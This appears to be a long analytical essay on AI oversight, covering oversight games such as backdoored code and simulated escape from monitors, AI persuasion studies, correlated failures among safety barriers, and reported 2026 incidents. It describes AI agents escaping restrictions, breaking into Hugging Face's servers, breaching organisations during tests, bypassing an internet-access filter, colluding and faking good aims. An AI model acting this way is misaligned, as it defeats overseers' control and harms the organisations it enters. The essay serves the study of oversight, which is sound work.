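A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. A player rated 200 points lower than the opponent should score about 24%, one rated 400 lower about 9%, and one rated 800 lower about 1%.

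The formula describes contests in which both sides start from the same position. A weak chess player with an extra queen can beat a much stronger one, and an overseer who controls a system's computers may have a similar advantage. Researchers therefore have to measure performance at oversight itself to estimate the odds that it will succeed.

Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker party supervise a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested language models in four games between a "Guard", which tries to maintain oversight, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They gave each model one rating for each role and compared these with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

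| Game | The Guard's task | Guard success at a 400-point general gap | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden killer among them | 13.5% | Both sides improved, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | The judge improved, the debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improved, the attacker faster |
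| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | The monitor improved, the AI barely did |

Debate's 51.7% success rate doesn't show that it is the safest form of oversight, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a Guard that acts at random almost never wins. The success rates also depend on how much general ability helps each side. In Backdoor Code, the attacker had to write a program that passed its normal tests and failed on one secret input. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no harder for the reviewer to spot.

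These success rates assume that developers use intermediate overseers where they help. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and so on. Suppose the target is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the task gives a Guard an 800-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. If the first overseer checked the target directly, it would effectively be 200 points behind and would succeed 24% of the time. With five steps of 200 points each, every Guard is effectively 600 points ahead of the model it checks and succeeds 96.9% of the time. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about an 86% chance that every check succeeds.

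If the task favours neither side, nested oversight lowers the chance of success. One check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two checks across 200-point gaps both succeed only 6% of the time. Nested oversight therefore depends on finding tasks that favour the overseer over an equally capable model. It also requires that a model that passes its check is trustworthy enough to become the next overseer.

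The exact percentages deserve little weight. The models Engels and colleagues tested covered a range of only 274 points, so results for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The games were simple, the researchers told the models to deceive, and the models are now old. The finding that task design changes the odds is more likely to last. OpenAI's monitoring tests support it, since Astra was generally harder to monitor than Sol from its chain of thought alone but easier from its actions alone.

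### AI persuasion

An overseer who can't judge a system's work directly may ask the system to explain it. This is risky if the system is better at persuading people than people are at resisting weak arguments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. Random members of the public moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points more, and AI about 13 points more. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

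The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

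In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again, a median of ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders and any effect on donations were no longer detectable.

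The experts in these experiments were the AI's rivals, so the results don't show that AI can talk an expert inspector into approving a dangerous system. There is a little evidence about expert audiences. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert debate coaches preferred the arguments, evidence and cases that the AI system produced, though the coaches may have preferred the arguments without believing them.

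Hackenburg and colleagues' most worrying result for oversight is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. An overseer's impression that an explanation is honest may therefore be very weak evidence that it is. The decay over ten months is also of limited comfort, because an overseer may talk to the same system every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

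The tie between the coached debaters and the slowed AI suggests a partial remedy. Overseers could limit the length and pace of a system's explanations and have someone else check each claim before they decide. This would remove an advantage that came largely from volume. It might not help against a later system that was exceptionally good at choosing a single misleading argument.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

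A common reply is that an overseer doesn't have to match a system's ability, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 attempts. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication easily, but no known method can factor a well-chosen product in a practical time. Simple software can also check a formal mathematical proof that no human could have discovered.

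The reply works only if the overseer has a clear standard for a good answer and a check that covers everything that could do harm. Multiplication meets both conditions, but a ten-year plan for running a company fails them, because people disagree about what counts as success and the results arrive too late to prevent a mistake.

Even computer programs can be hard to check. A reviewer can run a program and see that it gives the right answers, but a backdoor may affect only one input. If the program accepts two numbers of 32 bits each, there are 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The reviewer has to understand the code instead, and a capable author can make it hard to understand.

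Backdoor Code gives the reply some support. Even the strongest attackers had trouble winning more than half their games against the weakest reviewers. But much of the attackers' difficulty was in writing a backdoor that worked at all, and more capable models are likely to overcome that obstacle.

Developers can require an AI to produce work in a form that is easier to check, such as short programs with formal proofs of their most important properties. They may have to reject useful work that doesn't come in that form. This approach is promising for software and mathematics, but much less so for advice or strategy.

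### Borrowed ability

Overseers can also use AI tools to narrow the capability gap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites several studies in which feedback from small, specialised models improved a much stronger one. According to Zhao (2025), Hinton says that only other advanced AI systems could realistically restrain one that had gone wrong.

An overseer who relies on such a tool has to know that it is honest, that it is good enough at the check, and that it won't fail in the same way as the system it is checking. A person also has to decide what to do when the tool and the system disagree. Debate is meant to make that decision easier by having one AI point out the flaws in another's argument. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found preliminary evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but left open whether this holds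 for highly capable AI. If it is harder, the absence of anyone to refute false claims would help explain why Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners were so poor at noticing them. Engels and colleagues point out that debate fails if the two AI systems cooperate to deceive the judge.

Another reply is that people already depend on agents more capable than themselves. Most patients couldn't tell whether a surgeon had chosen the right operation, and most shareholders couldn't run the company they own. Yet patients are usually right to trust surgeons, and shareholders often make money.

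Patients can trust surgeons partly because other surgeons can judge their work. Medical boards examine candidates, hospitals compare death rates, and a surgeon who harms patients may lose a licence. Surgeons also gain little from a failed operation, and most care about their patients. Shareholders likewise rely on auditors, courts and the power to replace directors. These protections can fail even among humans. Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001 and its shareholders lost almost everything.

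The comparison supports trust in AI only if some independent party can judge the system's work and the system has either good motives or something to lose. Human experts can still judge current systems' work on many tasks. If a later system outperformed every expert, other AI systems would have to judge its work, and nobody has shown that the threat of a penalty would deter that system as it deters a surgeon.

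The overseers must also be able to manage without the agent. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive because other people know how to run a company. A firm that had handed its accounts, security and hiring to one AI system would have to find people who could take over the work before it could remove the system.

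## Redundant barriers and failures with a common cause

An overseer who can't fully trust any single check can use several. Engineers call this defence in depth. They put barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that harm occurs only if every barrier fails. The psychologist James Reason compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

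Suppose a plant has three barriers, and each fails once in every 100 demands (occasions when it has to work). If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Three mediocre barriers would together fail once in a million demands, which engineers could hardly achieve with one barrier.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a single cause that disables all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. That cause alone defeats the plant's protection once in 1,000 demands. The remaining failures still have to coincide by chance, so the total is:

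0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.001

The protection is now about 1,000 times weaker, although each barrier fails exactly as often as before.

The share of failures that come from a common cause, one tenth here, is called the beta factor. Karl Fleming, a nuclear engineer, introduced it in the 1970s, and according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model based on it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. In this model, extra barriers hardly help once the common cause dominates, so even ten barriers would still fail together about once in 1,000 demands. To reduce that to once in 10,000, engineers could make every barrier ten times as reliable or cut the beta factor from 10% to 1%.

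Engineers can reduce the risk of a common-cause failure by making the barriers different from one another. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends barriers that measure different quantities, use different technologies or take their power from different sources.

### The flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started to power the cooling pumps. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. A spare generator protects a reactor if the first one breaks down, but not if water reaches both. The IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* quotes an agency engineer as saying that the generators "were drowned". The water also reached some of the batteries that should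 have taken over from them, and three reactor cores melted.

One generator at reactor 6 kept running, and operators used it to power reactors 5 and 6, which did not melt down. It was air-cooled, so it didn't need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Two other air-cooled generators also survived, but water flooded the electrical panels connecting them to their reactors. Air cooling therefore helped only where the rest of the power supply stayed dry.

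After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA still considered defence in depth valid, but it recommended barriers that are independent and diverse enough not to fail together. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* reproduces these recommendations.

### What AI barriers have in common

Engineers can estimate a beta factor for pumps from records of past failures. Developers have few such records for AI safeguards, and the six features of advanced AI are all reasons to expect a high beta factor.

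Shared weaknesses are hard to find in neural networks because the networks are opaque. An inspector at Fukushima could have seen that the same flood would reach all the generators, but nobody can inspect two neural networks in the same way to see which blind spots they share. The risk is clearest when one copy of a model checks another, as when copies of Claude check each other's code at Anthropic. A monitor from a different company may still have some of the same weaknesses, because it may have learned from much of the same text.

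An AI's generality can leave the same gap in every barrier, because people may design them all from the same incomplete list of hazards. Self-modification lets a single update change several barriers at once if they run on the same model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that a shared model could bring down all three layers of an agent's protection. An AI's speed can defeat several human checks at once when one team has to handle all the alarms. A new model that is more capable than one overseer is probably also more capable than others of similar ability.

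With adversarial intelligence, the system's own objective becomes a common cause, since a system that wants to get past one barrier has the same reason to get past the next. Suppose one model in ten is trying to escape its restrictions. Such a model beats each of three barriers half the time, and the other models never try. Each barrier then fails for 5% of models. If developers multiplied these rates, they would expect all three barriers to fail for one model in 8,000. The true figure is:

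0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

That is one model in 80. The barriers in this example share no parts or blind spots, but the estimate is still wrong by a factor of 100.

### Seven alignment techniques

AI companies have also adopted defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2026) cite Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They ask whether alignment techniques, which aim to make a system act as its developers intend, tend to fail under the same conditions.

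They compare seven techniques. Developers can train a model on ratings from people (human feedback), on ratings from another AI that follows written principles (AI feedback), or on the answers of a less capable supervisor (weak-to-strong generalisation). In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined results. Representation engineering finds internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty and adjusts them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

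Dung and Mai then rate each technique against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions that give it a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Failure mode | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the technique's cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
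| Models learn early in training to fake good aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
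| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes. They are also the cheap techniques that fit easily into the way companies already train models. A developer who uses all three may catch more ordinary mistakes, but a model that learned early to fake good aims could defeat all three.

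Dung and Mai based their ratings on how each technique works and on published results, not on experiments of their own. For example, they rate human feedback as vulnerable to extreme capabilities because people can't reward true statements if they can't tell which ones are true. They rate it as safe from collusion because no second AI takes part. They rate debate well on deception because of mathematical results in which honest debaters win under idealised conditions.

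Some ratings in Dung and Mai's table are shaky because they don't match the text. Dung and Mai write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks the technique as safe from both. They treat sudden capability gains as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but as unclear in the table. They call the analysis exploratory, and the table is best read as a list of hypotheses. It can't be used to estimate a beta factor, because it identifies techniques that could fail together but not how often they would.

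### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

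Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer. Pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but only modestly.

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another, because a monitor with the same false belief will approve the mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. It also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

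Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a strong correlation among newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, r, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

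effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating rough quantities, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them were worth about 1.1.

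Even these figures can understate the danger, because a correlation describes only pairs of barriers, and harm requires all of them to fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

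Correlations also vary greatly with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a different set of 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 for Claude and Gemini. Developers therefore can't measure two models' correlation once and apply it to every job. All these studies measured honest mistakes, so they don't show how often models would fail together if one were trying to get past the other.

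### Choosing barriers that fail for different reasons

Developers can choose barriers with different weaknesses. Software engineers tried this decades ago by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which such programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training misread things in similar ways, and an ambiguous specification can mislead every team. But Les Hatton later showed that several versions can be more reliable than one even if their failures aren't independent.

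How developers combine the barriers matters too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had three models read chemical hazard statements. The vote failed in 1 of 90 runs, and the best model failed in none. They also point out that the vote-counting program is a single point of failure.

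With defence in depth, any one barrier should be able to block an action. A single model can then stop an action that a majority vote would allow, but there are more false alarms. Three independent barriers that each block 5% of harmless actions will together block about 14%.

The best-supported pair of barriers is an AI monitor and a limit set in ordinary software, such as a cap on the refunds an agent can issue. The software isn't trained on data and can't be persuaded, so it shares few weaknesses with the monitor. The pair works only for harms that software can measure, and only if the agent can't change the limit.

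A person and an AI monitor are also a promising pair. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI spots 70%. If their errors were independent, only 6% of hazards would get past both. But that figure is a projection, and nobody measured the correlation between their errors. The person should probably record a judgement before reading the AI's, since a persuasive explanation from the AI could lead the person to repeat its mistake.

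If both barriers have to be models, Hossain and colleagues' results favour combining a leading model with a weaker one whose weights are public. The errors of such pairs had a correlation of 0.07. However, the weaker judges were right only about two thirds of the time, and a weak overseer may be easy for a capable system to fool. Tieman and Markou offer another way to choose pairs, which is to compress the models' writing together and see how many patterns it shares. The pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. Differences in the meaning of what the models wrote did not predict this excess agreement.

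Monitors can also use different evidence. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that a monitor with access to the chain of thought would miss different things from one that sees only actions.

Dung and Mai favour combining debate with representation engineering, because in their table every failure mode except dangerous generalisation leaves at least one of the two working. This pair has the least evidence behind it, since they acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice. Under most of the failure modes they list, only one of the two techniques would still work, leaving no redundancy. Both could also fail at once, because early deception threatens representation engineering, collusion threatens debate, and a system willing to deceive its developers might well be willing to collude against them.

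Developers can test any set of barriers together and apply the 3/n rule to joint failures, instead of multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates. The test attacks would have to be as skilful as the system's own, and an attack that gets past one barrier should count as a warning even if the next barrier stops it.

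## Trial and error, and the case that ordinary engineering is enough

Some faults appear only in use, however carefully engineers combine safety barriers. Boilers, bridges and aircraft became safer because people studied their failures and changed the rules for building and running them.

Boiler explosions killed thousands of people on American steamboats in the nineteenth century. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. On land, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people. The state then wrote rules for boiler design, and mechanical engineers published a national code about ten years later.

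The Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as happens on every flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of an opening. Makers of later airliners changed their designs and tested whole cabins for this kind of metal fatigue. In 1967, the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed and killed 46 people. Investigators traced the collapse to a crack about a tenth of an inch deep in one link of its suspension chain, and Congress ordered national standards for bridge inspection.

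People can learn by trial and error only if they survive a failure and can still investigate it and build again. The failures they study must also resemble the ones they want to prevent. The Comet inquiry met both conditions, because the crashes left the aircraft industry intact and investigators could study the failure in a water tank, where metal cracks much as it does in flight.

A simple model shows how much survival matters. Imagine a machine that fails in 10% of uses, and engineers who halve that rate each time they investigate a failure. They need 17 failures to bring the rate below one in a million:

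0.1 × (1/2)^17 ≈ 0.0000008

If each failure has a 5% chance of ending the effort, the engineers have a 42% chance (0.95^17) of getting through all 17 failures. The model also assumes that every lesson still applies to the next version of the machine.

### When an error cannot be repaired

Carlsmith doubts that advanced AI would leave room for so many errors. He observes that building a plane that flies is generally easier than building one that flies safely, and that most technologies had crashes or explosions before they became as safe as they are now. Unlike a crashed plane, an AI system that had gained power against its developers' wishes might copy itself and become harder to stop over time, as an escaped virus does. Carlsmith therefore thinks such systems need much higher safety standards than bridges and planes meet even now, after generations of trial and error. He finds little comfort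 in the safety records of nuclear plants and high-security biological laboratories, where people already try hardest to avoid a serious mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI would break both conditions at once. In a passage that Adler quotes, they describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it could do both. Developers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it on the first try. Adler stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider the problem impossible. They think people could solve it with enough attempts, as they did with flight, if the failures were survivable.

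Developers might hope to avoid this by building a way to catch mistakes, such as a monitor that switches off a misbehaving system before it escapes. Adler points out that the monitor would have to work the first time it mattered. He is torn about this argument because he feels that some scheme like this should make the system safer.

Space probes are Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a machine that nobody can go and fix. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), describes the loss of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent one to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

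Yudkowsky's second example is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded. The engineers had experience from earlier probes and knew the physics very well, but no test on Earth fully reproduced those eleven months.

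He also answers the objection that developers will get many tries because AI will improve gradually. He argues that being able to correct small errors within a project does not mean the whole project can be redone if it fails. A company can redesign a shoe many times, but it cannot start again if it runs out of money. France fought many battles in 1940 but could not refight the campaign after losing it.

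These examples show that a repair mechanism can fail and that careful testing can miss something, but not that AI will be as hard to reach as a probe. Viking was beyond repair because it was on Mars, whereas developers can stop an AI system and restore an earlier copy. The comparison holds only for a system that could block or escape those corrections. NASA also recovered from its losses, sending copies of most of Mars Observer's instruments to Mars on a later probe that worked.

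### How much developers can learn beforehand

Most of Yudkowsky's critics accept that some attempt will be the first dangerous one, but they disagree with him about how much developers can learn before then. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who expects to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. The commenter also quotes Sam Marks, another researcher, who suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Another commenter replies that developers may learn something and still not learn enough.

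A short formula separates the two kinds of progress. Let t be the probability that methods proven on weaker systems also work on a system that could resist correction. Let p be the chance of disaster if they do work, and q the chance if they don't. Then:

P(disaster) = t × p + (1 − t) × q

If t is 0.8, p is 0.001 and q is 0.5, the risk is about 10%. It would still be 10% even if more trial and error on weak systems brought p down to zero. To reduce it further, developers would need to raise t, by finding methods that carry over, or lower q, by limiting what a system can do when the methods fail. These numbers are illustrative, and one commenter objected that Yudkowsky's post gives no basis for estimating the real ones.

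Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues for a high t. He says Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why there would be a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could defeat humanity. They may be assuming that machine intelligence will jump past some threshold, as human intelligence did when our ancestors' brains grew. Without such a jump, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Each step would then be small, but a fault could still be dangerous if it stayed hidden until a system was strong enough to act on it.

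### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), makes the fullest argument that ordinary engineering is enough. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough or drastic policies. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

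Part of their case is that new technology spreads slowly. A new AI method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories needed almost 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Dangerous uses spread most slowly. A program called AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not let them learn from unlimited crashes.

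Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change its surroundings). They expect capabilities to keep growing. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a capable enough system will gain power, and conclude that developers must get its goals right. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining power, and they put less trust in efforts to shape a system's goals.

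They favour methods between leaving safety to the model and having a person approve every action, since that person soon starts approving without checking. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use, and monitors can call in a person when something looks wrong. Circuit breakers can stop a system that passes a limit. Engineers can give it only the access it needs, a principle known as least privilege, and make its actions reversible.

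Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary business practice also screens out badly behaved systems. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with a factory. They call deception by AI an important engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it. They acknowledge that companies may compete by neglecting safety, as steamboat operators and early airlines did, but regulators stopped this in both industries by making companies pay for accidents.

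Their policy for catastrophic risks is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from many kinds of harm. It includes early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and stronger computer security. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone. They admit that some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would adopt these cautiously and be ready to change course.

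Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, because some readers had taken "normal" to mean that adapting to AI would be easy. *At a glance* lists their more recent essays. In one from May 2026, they discuss whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and in its subtitle they urge readers not to skip "the hard work of AI governance". In another, from August, they argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In the two case studies on that subject, by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), agents did all the engineering for research questions from unpublished papers, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. This counts against an imminent jump in capability, though two cases are a small sample.

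Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* and also concluded that AI safety research naturally extends older safety practice. For example, work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on controlling agents resembles control theory. Noise and unusual data were the most common of the eight types of risk they found. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a system would let people correct it. Their search ended in November 2023, but these counts suggest that ordinary methods had the most support on problems where the system doesn't resist correction.

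### LeCun's turbojets

LeCun's comparison with turbojets is also an argument for trial and error. In 1930 nobody had run a turbojet, so nobody could have known which parts would fail. Germany's Jumo 004, one of the first in service, often lasted only 10 to 25 hours. Airliner engines now commonly run for more than 10,000 hours before they need to come off the wing. Engineers achieved this by running engines until they broke and improving the parts that failed.

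Turbojets met both conditions for learning. An engine that broke on a test stand endangered only the people nearby, and it broke much as it would have in the air. LeCun is right that detailed safety work has to wait for a real design. But his comparison with 1930 fits AI less well than it once did, because developers now have capable agents whose failures they can study. If a later system could resist correction, developers could learn from its failures as turbojet engineers did only if the first serious one were survivable.

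### The critics' replies

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption, but denies that slow adoption makes AI a normal technology. The slowness comes from institutions rather than from AI, and a gradual change can still be unlike any before it. The post also disputes their claim that AI is not usefully more intelligent than people working with AI, since by that definition every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. In chess, human-computer teams once beat computers alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped.

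Narayanan and Kapoor had explained chess as a case where speed matters, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The post calls such predictions false or soon to be false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers, which weakens the prediction about persuasion. But their participants gave up only part of a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that tests with such low stakes reveal little about dangerous persuasion.

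The Hugging Face incident is a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect risks to come mainly from the deployment of AI, so they are confident that slow diffusion will leave enough time. Yet nearly all the agents involved were copies of an unreleased internal model, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. The agents also broke into Hugging Face's servers, so they gained access without having to earn anyone's trust. But the incident supports much of Narayanan and Kapoor's engineering advice. The controls they recommend would have helped, and OpenAI later found in tests that ordinary product safeguards could make such attacks far less likely.

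### Whether "AI is different" can be tested

People who warn about AI often answer the safety record of an earlier technology by saying that a capable enough AI could get around whatever made that technology safe. Some critics object that no observation could refute this, because present systems are too weak to test it and nobody can observe the later ones. They suggest that this is why people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%. Matthew Barnett and two co-authors titled their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. 80,000 Hours includes it in a list of critiques in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*.

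Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower point when they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements ruled out a hit.

The charge is fair against the bare claim that AI is different, but much weaker against claims about specific differences, which researchers can measure. They could have found that no model searches for ways around a sandbox or recognises a test, but some models do both. The opposite premise, that AI is not different, is no easier to refute. As *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out, if the failure of past predictions of upheaval were enough to dismiss new ones, nobody could ever predict a change larger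 than those before it. The claim about a system that could defeat its overseers remains hard to test, because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment.

### Pauses and new rules in 2026

The events of 2026 followed the pattern of earlier accidents in many ways. OpenAI and Hugging Face survived the July attack, and OpenAI let outside investigators examine it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also began to rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

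Anthropic also had its own failures to learn from. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that the company's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later adopted its 14-day wait for new frontier models.

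But OpenAI's first round of changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

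Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly count all this as evidence that companies respond to accidents. It is also evidence against the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI system starts a plague and nobody suspects it. Kraus had called the story's lack of testing and regulation implausible. Even so, OpenAI was slow to discover that the agents in the July attack were its own.

The new rules are also weaker than a boiler code, because the companies chose most of them and can drop them. In February 2026, before these incidents, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A boiler maker could not opt out of the law when a competitor moved ahead.

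### Evidence that the lessons carry over

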